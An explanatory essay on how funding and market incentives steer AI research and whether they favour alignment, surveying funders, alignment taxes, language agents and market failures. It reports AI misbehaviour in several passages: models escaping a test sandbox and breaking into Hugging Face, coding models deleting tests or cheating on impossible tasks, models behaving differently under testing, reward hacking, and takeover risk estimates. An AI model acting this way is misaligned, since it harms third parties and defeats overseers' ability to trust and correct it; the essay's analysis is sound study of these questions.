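# How economic incentives steer AI research between incremental, alignment-friendly improvements and fundamentally new systems

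## Who pays for AI research and what they expect back

Companies do most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) research, and their investors expect a return. How large a return they expect, and how soon, affects which research the companies do. Some of it makes existing AI systems better, cheaper or more reliable, while some aims at systems that run on different principles. Investors, economists and AI safety researchers disagree about which kind market incentives favour, and about whether the result is AI that is easier or harder to keep under human direction.

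Some argue that the market rewards small improvements to existing systems, including those that make them easier to direct and correct. Others argue that the market pays only for safety that customers can see. Still others expect investors to fund fundamentally new kinds of AI as well. Each view depends on assumptions about who the funders are and how they get their money back.

### Incremental and new research

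Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that learn to predict text. Each model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it predicts from an input. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens. At each step, the model estimates which token comes next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. This does not yet make it useful, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

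Developers therefore refine the model by training it on examples of good answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training moves the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Labs also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, where the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model.

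Research falls roughly into three groups, according to how much of this recipe it keeps.

Improvements within the current approach keep all of it. For example, a lab might improve refinement training by changing how it collects and uses people's ratings, so that the model outputs "I don't know" more often and produces fewer made-up facts.

Modifications keep the training on text but replace part of the model's design. Nearly all leading models write one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. A diffusion model for text drafts a whole block at once, then refines it over several passes. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, reports that supporters of the method expect much faster output because the computer can process many tokens in parallel.

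Departures from current language models change what the model learns to predict or when it learns. A world model predicts how an environment will change, often from video or sensor data, instead of predicting the next token. Companies such as World Labs are building world models because they believe training on text can improve models only up to a point. A continual learning system keeps updating its weights while in use and must do so without losing what it learned earlier.

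In a simple split between incremental and fundamentally new research, block-by-block generation is incremental, because the model still learns from text and goes through refinement. Radical Ventures, however, lists diffusion as a new paradigm alongside world models and reinforcement learning in simulators, although frontier labs already use reinforcement learning to refine language models. A world model can also share its internal design with a language model. What counts as new also changes over time. Training ever larger language models was an unproven idea when OpenAI staked its future on it, but now counts as the standard approach. Start-ups seeking money and the firms that invest in them both have a reason to describe the start-ups' research as new, so their labels deserve some caution.

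### The funders

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models. Anthropic and OpenAI fund their research with both customer revenue and investors' money. Anthropic published its accounts in 2026, before selling shares to the public. In the first half of the year, it had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Only $2.38 billion of the computing bill went on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

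Spending of this kind pays off only if it leads to models that people buy. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, 79% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and the rest came from subscriptions.

Revenue does not yet cover what the labs plan to spend, so investors fill the gap. Tom's Hardware puts the average cost of Anthropic's five largest computing contracts at about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, while the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange in November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't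 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In March, OpenAI's revenue was running at $2 billion a month. It raised $122 billion in the first quarter, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026).

People who buy shares in a lab mostly hope that the shares will rise in value. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns buyers that the company must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of its directors.

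Large technology companies spend more than the labs do. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. This money is for data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, and the total is a poor guide to their research budgets. Much of the equipment is used for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

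These companies recover the money in several ways. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also rent computers to it, resell its Claude models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 for computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. As long as Anthropic can pay, Amazon and Google collect this rent regardless of what kind of research runs on the machines.

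Until the expected income from AI arrives, older businesses pay much of the cost. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* describes advertising and retail businesses that support the AI spending while their own growth weakens. Shareholders have noticed the weaker growth. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in a day in October after disappointing results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

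Chip makers can gain from an investment in AI research both when their shares in a company rise and when that company buys chips. Nvidia invests in AI model start-ups more actively than any venture firm, according to Radical Ventures, and computing typically accounts for well over half of a new research-led lab's spending. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and other suppliers also joined Google and Microsoft in a $26 billion purchase of Anthropic shares that accompanied its stock market listing. No reliable total exists for chip makers alone. Methods that need many chips are worth more to chip makers than methods that need few.

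Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies. A fund usually has a fixed term of about ten years in which to return money to the pension funds, universities and other institutions that supplied it. To do that, it needs its companies to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer. Most of its investments will return little, so the fund depends on a few very large successes, as Anthropic's listing was for its early backers.

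AI companies worldwide raised $495.5 billion in venture investment in the first three quarters of 2026, according to figures from the data firm CB Insights that Kommersant published in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). This total cannot be added to the sums above because they overlap: OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for $227 billion of it. Neolabs, recent start-ups that scientists founded to pursue research, have raised much less, about $40 billion over roughly three years by Radical Ventures' count. They often raise money before they have a product.

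Investors find it harder to get their money out than to put it in. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 private companies valued at a billion dollars or more were still waiting to do so, according to the PitchBook figures in National Law Review's *Q3 2026*. PitchBook (2026) attributes much of the delay to a mismatch between private and public market prices, which plentiful private money makes worse.

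Governments pay for AI research through grants, defence contracts and public computing centres. In return, they want scientific knowledge, military or economic security, and industries that employ people and pay tax at home. A grant normally gives the government no share of any profit. The money comes from so many separate budgets that it is hard to give a reliable total.

Donors want no money back, so they can pay for work that no customer would buy. Some of the largest gifts now planned come from the success of a frontier lab. Anthropic's seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that a new company fund, staff pledges and matching gifts from the company could together provide $156 billion. These pledges are to charity in general, and AI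 research may receive only part of the money. Their value also depends on Anthropic's share price, so these donors are less independent of the market than donors usually are.

### Horizons, spillovers and externalities

AI's funders vary widely in their investment horizons, meaning how long they will wait for a return. Shareholders in a listed company see results every three months and can sell the same day. A venture fund can wait for years but not indefinitely, and a donor may never need a return.

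Funders also differ in how much of a result's value they can keep. The value that goes to others is called the spillover. The best-known example in AI is the transformer, the network design inside today's language models. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and it has since improved systems for biology, robotics and image generation. Google has earned a great deal from the transformer, but so have competitors that didn't pay for the research behind it. A company that expects this kind of spillover has less reason to fund research, even when the results would be very valuable to society.

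An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price does not include it. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, since the factory's customers do not pay for the laundry. Spillovers are beneficial externalities, but AI can also produce harmful ones. If a criminal uses an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss even though it neither built nor bought the system. That loss does not appear in the developer's accounts unless the developer has to pay for it through the law or an insurer.

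### Alignment as a separate question

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If a user asks an assistant to clear a crowded inbox, an assistant that deletes every message is badly aligned, because the user wanted the messages sorted and answered. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system instead of a merely useful one. A design or change is alignment-friendly if it makes a system easier to direct, inspect or correct.

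None of these definitions refers to whether the system is new, but debates about incentives often treat novelty and alignment as the same question. A writer shows that companies prefer incremental research and concludes that the market favours safer AI, or shows that investors are funding new kinds of system and concludes that the danger is growing. Both conclusions need a further argument about how a particular design affects alignment, because incremental and new systems can each be aligned or misaligned.

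| | Easier to align | Harder to align |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Incremental improvement** | Refinement training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably | Reinforcement learning that raises test scores but teaches the model to exploit mistakes in the marking |
| **Fundamentally new system** | A system that checks each complete answer against rules that people wrote and can read | A system that keeps learning in use, and so may change after its safety tests |

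The entries are possibilities and would not hold for every system of the kind. The rule-checking design resembles what Radical Ventures calls energy-based models, which score whole candidate answers against a set of constraints. It would help with alignment only if people could write down the constraints that matter, which is easy for a timetable and hard for a request such as "be honest". Continual learning could let a system take in a correction the same day, whereas today's models must usually wait for another round of training. Some incremental changes also have mixed effects. Training a model to write out its reasoning gives people something to inspect, but it also makes the model better at long tasks that nobody watches closely.

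## The view that the market rewards incremental systems that are easier to align

Many people who expect companies to prefer incremental research also expect that preference to help with alignment. They argue that an AI system is worth less to customers if it misbehaves. A bank can't use an assistant that shows one client's details to another, and a programmer gains nothing from a coding tool that deletes a failing test and reports success. On this view, a developer that makes its model follow instructions more reliably can charge more for it or sell it to more people, so it will pay for this work as long as the extra revenue covers the cost.

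A developer can usually make the quickest improvements to a system it already sells. Users report faults, engineers know where to look, and improvements from another round of refinement training can reach every customer within weeks. A fundamentally new system might need years of work before anyone learned what its faults were. Funders who want quick returns will therefore prefer to pay for fixes to existing systems. If the argument is right, this funding will also make those systems easier to direct and correct.

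### Repairs that pay for themselves

*Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's success in terms of "synergies" between its safety research and building models that businesses want, because businesses value trust and reliability. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and only evidence about what customers buy can test it.

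Past models give the argument some support. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released models, observed what went wrong and patched the problems in later versions, much as manufacturers made cars and planes safer. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, so they gain if people believe this process is enough.

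Their essay answers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that patching will stop working once an AI is strong enough to defeat any attempt to correct it. They say developers would then need a solution that worked on the first try, and tests on weaker systems could not confirm it in advance. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a long middle stage, in which systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. The reply works only if developers notice failures during that stage and can recover from them.

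In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing broke out of a sealed-off test environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. OpenAI at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

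Since then, companies have had a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety, according to the essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*. That fits the argument, since misbehaviour had become more expensive. But the model mainly responsible was for internal research, so no customer could have refused to buy it. The break-in also harmed another company, an externality that OpenAI would feel mostly through its reputation and the threat of new laws.

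Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, made a related argument to Canadian parliamentarians. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called distrust the main barrier to wider use of AI. He said that tools built and tested for one purpose, such as mathematics or keeping a calendar, would do more for the economy than the industry's present course, which leans towards replacing human labour wholesale. If he is right about the economics, companies seeking profit should already be turning to such tools. Those that are not have either misjudged the market or expect to earn more by replacing workers than by selling tools people trust.

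### Language agents

The best example for this view would be a design that is both easy to sell and easy to align. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language agents are such a design. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, plans and memories in readable text. It uses the model to summarise what it has observed and adds the summary to a memory file. It then sends the model the goal and the relevant memories, prompts it for a plan and acts on that plan.

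Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town full of such agents. Each agent had a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals. The program stored each agent's observations in a "memory stream", which soon grew too long to use whole, so a language model scored the memories for importance and picked out the relevant ones. The model also drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day, which it could revise. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day planning to run in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

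Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three problems in alignment. One is reward misspecification, in which the score that guides training fails to capture what the developer wants. Researchers tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. With RLHF, an agent meant to grasp a ball learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people rating it. The developer of a language agent can instead write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's general knowledge to interpret this sensibly.

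Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other settings. In one game, agents trained where chests were common and keys were scarce. When researchers moved them to a setting with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys as an end in itself. A language agent with the written goal of opening chests would have no reason to collect more keys than it could use.

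The remaining problem is uninterpretability, which means that people often can't tell why a neural network produces a particular output. The language model inside a language agent is just as opaque, but people can read the agent's goals and plans in its text files. They could also have a weaker AI check those files and shut down any agent that was planning to seize power.

To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from estimates that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made in 2021. Carlsmith considered the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. He split the route to catastrophe into four steps and gave each a probability, assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower three of these probabilities in two ways. In the larger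 reduction, they divide two by ten and halve the third. In the more modest one, they halve two and cut the third by a quarter.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Larger reductions | Modest reductions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI without that safeguard | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
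| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four multiplied** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer these reductions as illustrations and say they find precise probabilities hard to assign. They intend the figures to allow for the chance that developers choose some other design, which makes the lower figure, 0.05%, hard to defend. If other designs keep the original 10% risk, a total of 0.05% requires the chance of developers using one to be below 0.5%. The 1.9% figure allows a chance of up to about 19%.

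The safety argument therefore depends on an economic one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to be widely adopted because they plan better than rival systems and take instructions in ordinary language. They also think that governments, companies and consumers prefer systems they can understand, and that the safety benefits will attract investment. But they don't claim that the market guarantees this result, and they urge researchers and funders to choose language agents over agents trained by reinforcement learning. They concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that need practical skill or experiment, which would give companies an incentive to move money into reinforcement learning. In that case, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would combine the two, with a language agent making the plans and reinforcement learning supplying narrow skills.

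Their forecast of adoption has held up well. Claude Code, a coding agent that broadly fits their description, greatly increased the use of Anthropic's models, as Kahn reports. But developers now use reinforcement learning to train the language models inside such agents, so the two approaches Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted have partly merged.

Readable text helps only if it governs what the agent does. A reader commenting on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper noted that people plan with beliefs and desires they have never written down, and asked how much of this an agent's text files could capture. If they capture too little, an agent that relies on them will lose to competitors that don't. If the model supplies the rest from its weights, the agent may act on something nobody can read.

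Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a version of this worry, in which a future model secretly pursues its own goals while planning someone's Valentine's Day party. They think this is unlikely because the model does not know that its outputs drive an agent. That reason fails for models trained specifically to work as agents. Their second reason is that the model's weights stay fixed in use, so it could follow a long plan only by leaving notes in a memory file that people can read. This reason is better, although people might still misread the notes. Goldstein has since become more pessimistic about alignment in general. With Cappelen and Hawthorne, he raises several challenges to the hope that it will keep powerful AI safe, including that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones.

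The philosopher Inchul Yum raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that an agent that is easier to align is also easier for criminals to direct. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, would come with better AI whether or not anyone solved alignment. Yum also leaves out the catastrophe that language agents would make less likely. This answers the claim that alignment does more harm than good, but the market argument still faces a difficulty, because criminals will also pay for an agent that follows instructions.

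### Alignment windfalls

Language agents are one design that might be both safer and more profitable. Elicit, a company that makes an AI assistant for researchers, offers a more general version of this idea. It sorts investments that a company expects to help align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society as a whole) by their expected effect on profit over the next 3 to 12 months. It calls those expected to lower profit alignment taxes and those expected to raise it alignment windfalls.

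Several kinds of safety work are taxes by this test. Training an image-recognition model to withstand deliberately misleading pictures takes more data and can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Checking how a system would behave in unfamiliar conditions earns nothing while conditions stay familiar. An agent that avoids gathering resources and influence may make less money for its owner in the short term.

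RLHF is the standard example of a windfall. It is expensive, but it produces a model that companies can sell. When a volunteer tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had tuned only to be helpful, the model proposed targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress. Releasing that version would have been a serious liability, and further tuning made the product safer and more valuable. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings may also be windfalls, since they help developers find ordinary bugs as well as signs of deception.

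Elicit's product uses factored cognition, which means splitting a hard problem into small tasks that people can check. To review the evidence on a drug, such a system might search for trials, discard those that don't meet the criteria, extract their results and combine them. The user can inspect every stage. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on what they publish, so they will pay for answers they can trace. The company says it therefore doesn't need one team to build the product and another to make it reliable.

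One advantage start-ups have in finding windfalls is that they try many ideas. Perhaps 90% of start-ups fail completely and only 1.5% do reasonably well, but the few large successes keep founders trying. Elicit also acknowledges that start-ups are short-sighted. They tend to plan only a month or two ahead, and most of their decisions are small additions to what already works. They choose only among the options they know about, and a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret.

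For this reason, supporters of the idea don't expect the market to find the best windfalls on its own. They want researchers to discover and publicise them, and regulation to make unsafe approaches more expensive. Public awareness could also help. An AI company might one day build its brand on safety, as Volvo did with features such as airbags and crumple zones, but probably not until more people understand the risks.

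The test is weak because it relies on what a company expects. A company can measure its profit within a year, but it can't learn in that time whether a technique will work on much more powerful systems. RLHF rewards whatever people rate highly, which can go wrong, as the arm in front of the camera shows. Customers likewise pay for systems that appear to do what they want. A technique can therefore pass the profit half of the test by improving that appearance, while the company sincerely expects it to help with alignment.

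Some founders would rather sell safety as a separate product. *AI safety needs startups* argues that a business has better access to capital and information than a charity, and can more easily build monitoring into sensitive industries. Critics often reply that such companies have a poor record of keeping to their purpose. Their usual example, included in *Why AI safety should be for profit*, is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Even a company that keeps to its purpose may have limited influence if its tools are not part of the AI systems that earn most of the money.

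### Alignment as a way to win the race

Some people make the bolder claim that solving alignment will decide who wins the race to AGI. They expect public attention to grow as AI becomes more powerful, until regulators, journalists, employees and boards refuse to let a lab release a system that many experts think has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. A lab that could show its system was safe might then be the only one able to sell its system. Even a 50% chance of such a barrier would make a convincing solution very valuable. They compare the likely response to the one to covid-19 in early 2020, when few Americans were paying attention in February and much of the country was in lockdown weeks later. They expect the response to AI to be just as clumsy and accept that it might not work.

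They also think labs are doing too little. Current methods rely on human supervision, and people can't reliably check 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to understand. Their claim is about what labs would do if they understood their own interests, and labs may not come to understand those interests in time.

Critics reply that commercial pressure leads companies to remove visible misbehaviour. A model that had learned what testers look for could pass their tests without being aligned, and more of the usual training might only make it better at passing. Supporters answer that governments and outside experts will demand stronger evidence than customers do. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether anyone will be able to tell an aligned system from one that only acts aligned, and partly about whether governments will require companies to show that their systems are aligned.

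The reaction to the Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, formed an alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. Days earlier, many of the same companies had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban models whose weights anyone can download. Restricting release would not have prevented the attack, because the models involved were still in internal testing.

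### Market forces and the values of AI systems

Some supporters of the market view go further and argue that customers and regulators will shape the values of AI systems more than developers will. A company that ignores what its customers want loses them to competitors, and the law limits them all. These supporters expect products to become gradually more capable under the same pressures as today's, with no single moment when the "first AGI" appears and its makers' wishes take over. The rules of the market would then matter more than the character of any lab's chief executive.

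Supporters of this argument assume that developers have solved the technical problem of giving a system the values they choose, so the argument can't show that the market will solve it. Competition may also be weak, because training costs so much that few companies can afford it and much of the venture money goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters accept that such concentration, or a government takeover of AI development, would give the developers' own values more weight.

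Customers' wishes can also lead companies to make harmful products. Amodei told Kahn that companies that depend on consumers' attention have an incentive to make their products addictive, and that selling to businesses fits better with safety. If he is right, the values the market favours depend on who is paying.

### Alignment by default

The broadest claim is that alignment will happen by default, without exceptional effort. Ordinary training techniques might be enough. If they aren't, competition to sell useful and harmless products might lead companies to find better ones. If competition also fails, governments might achieve alignment with familiar tools such as liability law and compulsory audits. One person who divides the claim this way gives a probability of roughly 15% that ordinary techniques are enough, 30% that they are enough only with market incentives, 20% that conventional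 regulation is needed as well, and 35% that the world needs something more unusual. Those guesses give a 45% chance that techniques and markets together are enough.

The November 2025 essay *Alignment will happen by default* offers evidence mainly about alignment techniques. In one kind of test, a model plays a stock trader who receives an illegal tip and hints from colleagues to use it. The rate of misconduct is close to 100% when the instructions clearly favor it and close to 0% when they clearly oppose it, which suggests that the model is trying to work out what people want and has no hidden aim. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

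Some replies to the essay describe less encouraging cases. One user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and received invented ones that looked exactly like what the user wanted. Others thought this was an ordinary error, since a model that fills a gap with plausible text will naturally produce something that suits the request. Another reply cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, which cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to report the problem instead.

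Whatever caused the invented quotations, a user who doesn't check them is satisfied and has no reason to pay more for an honest system. A large company could be in the same position if its AI pleases the board and passes every audit people know how to run.

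## The view that the market underfunds the harder safety research

A company has a reason to stop its AI from inventing quotations once customers notice them, but much less reason to study failures that customers would never notice or that would hurt somebody else. People who hold this view accept that the profit motive leads to some safety work. They expect it to produce plenty of refinement training for current products and too little of the slower research that might keep much more capable systems under control.

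People who hold this view give three reasons. Some of the harm from unsafe AI falls on people who neither made nor bought it. Rivals can use the results of safety research without paying for them. And buyers often can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, so they won't pay more for safety. Liability law can address the first problem by making companies pay for harm to outsiders. Joint funding can support research that rivals would copy, and independent testing can help buyers judge which systems are safe.

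### Harm to outsiders

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls harm to outsiders a typical market failure. Its example is someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without their consent. Companies have less incentive to prevent such harm, especially when it is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace to its source.

Externalities are also harder to correct when they affect more people. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually defends free markets, uses a noisy bakery as its first example. The baker can offer the neighbours free bread, or those who mind the noise can move. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, there are too many residents to bargain with, but a government can measure the air and set limits. Limiting pollution that affects the whole planet requires governments to agree with one another,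 which is even harder when the benefits come now and the damage later. With AI, people also disagree about whether the danger exists.

The economist suggests letting AI companies agree to slow down, though competition law normally discourages such agreements. One reader objected that each company would gain by breaking the agreement. Another pointed out that bargaining over harm depends on secure property rights, which an AI that overthrew governments would eliminate.

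*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs would go with and without such an agreement. Three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. Competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them to the pace best for all three together, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

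Labs race partly because each considers only its own share of the danger it creates, and partly because arriving first improves its chance of winning the market. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the contest for the market and the rest to the externality, the danger labs impose on each other. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%. Making labs pay for that danger would therefore leave much of the race in place. The full externality is larger than Gan's figure because the model includes only the labs' potential losses, not everyone else's.

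Spending more on safety would also reduce risk less than slowing down. In Gan's model, labs normally use 5% of their computing power for safety. Raising that to 25% at every lab would cut the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. For the same reason, Gan is sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Its audits could reduce risk, but they would not change how much a lab gains from going faster.

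### Results that rivals can use

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains why spillovers affect some safety research more than the rest. Much safety research makes small improvements to established techniques such as RLHF, which labs need for their products and have refined extensively. Exploratory research, by contrast, has upfront costs and may fail, and even if it succeeds, the result may be an idea that a rival can copy. It includes attempts to build AI with mathematically checkable safety guarantees, and ways of getting useful work from a system that may be trying to deceive its users.

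Economists find that ideas such as algorithms spill over to other companies more often than buildings or machines do. Competition can make underfunding worse, because a safety project costs the same however many customers a company has, and a company with a smaller market share has fewer sales over which to spread that cost. Trout therefore strongly suspects that labs undersupply exploratory safety research, but says nobody yet knows how much of it advanced AI will need.

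Spillovers can't be the whole explanation, because research that makes models more capable also spills over and labs spend billions on it. The two kinds of research differ in how much a lab can earn before its rivals catch up. A lab can sell a more capable model immediately, so a lead of a few months is worth a lot, whereas a method for controlling a system that nobody has built yet improves no current product.

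Trout's example of profitable safety work is stopping models from inventing facts. Unreliable models put off cautious customers such as banks, so the company that solved the problem would have a large advantage. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such advantage. A start-up that is losing money may also worry more about falling behind than about a lawsuit that may never come.

As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that labs rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded its only team devoted to controlling future superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% wanted safety research prioritized more. Fewer people chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that rare catastrophes are more neglected. The survey is weak evidence for this because it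 measured opinions, not spending, and people may have reacted to the wording for other reasons.

Spillovers from capabilities research could have the opposite effect on safety. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace best for them as a group. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. Still, a rule that helped companies keep the value of all their discoveries might increase funding for safety research but also intensify the race.

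### Safety that buyers cannot check

Customers willing to pay for a safer system may not know which one is safer. Economists call a market with this problem a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad second-hand car. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price for both, and owners of good cars have less reason to sell.

The user study *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulates a market of this kind for AI assistants. Some assistants are lemons, and some lemons still score well in outside tests. The study varies how much participants learn about each system and about how common lemons are. A simple badge can reduce harmful choices, but only if the low rating reliably identifies the bad systems.

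A reliable badge for a general-purpose model is hard to design. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests.

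Developers know more than buyers about the safety of their systems, since they often don't publish the results of their internal tests. But they can't fully check safety either. Makers of equipment in mature safety-critical industries must often meet a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. An honest lab may therefore be unable to prove that its system deserves a higher price.

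Trout thinks buyers can judge everyday reliability fairly well, because reviewers and public tests reveal invented facts and faulty code. Businesses find it harder to predict what will happen when they use a system throughout their operations. Some insurers now sell cover for AI products, which gives buyers a useful signal because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. When Trout wrote, these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents that hurt customers.

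### Who pays when several firms use one model

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much companies would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. Tsoy considers a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses business or pays a penalty. The provider pays nothing directly, but it can charge agencies more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

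The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect for training the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and demand then determines their prices.

Tsoy solves the stages in reverse order, because each company anticipates what the others will do later. A firm's costs follow the formula

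c = a + b/n^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| c | The firm's cost for each unit it produces, including the cost of accidents but not the provider's fee |
| a | What that cost would be with a perfectly trained model |
| b | The extra accident cost when the model has had no additional safety training |
| n | The effective number of safety examples used in training, which is 1 before any additional training |
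| β | A positive number that determines how quickly more examples reduce the extra cost |

Suppose b is 0.1 and β is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. With 100 effective examples, the extra accident cost is 0.1 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.01. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.001, a tenth as much. Cutting it to a tenth again would take a million examples and save only another 0.0009.

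The number is "effective" because a firm's own data suits its work better than the provider's does. If a firm collects k examples and the provider collects s, the effective number is n = k + s^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's data transfers. (Tsoy also uses n for the provider's data.) With ρ at 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider count as much as 100 of the firm's own, but every firm benefits from them.

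A firm keeps adding data until one more example costs as much as it saves. This happens when

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

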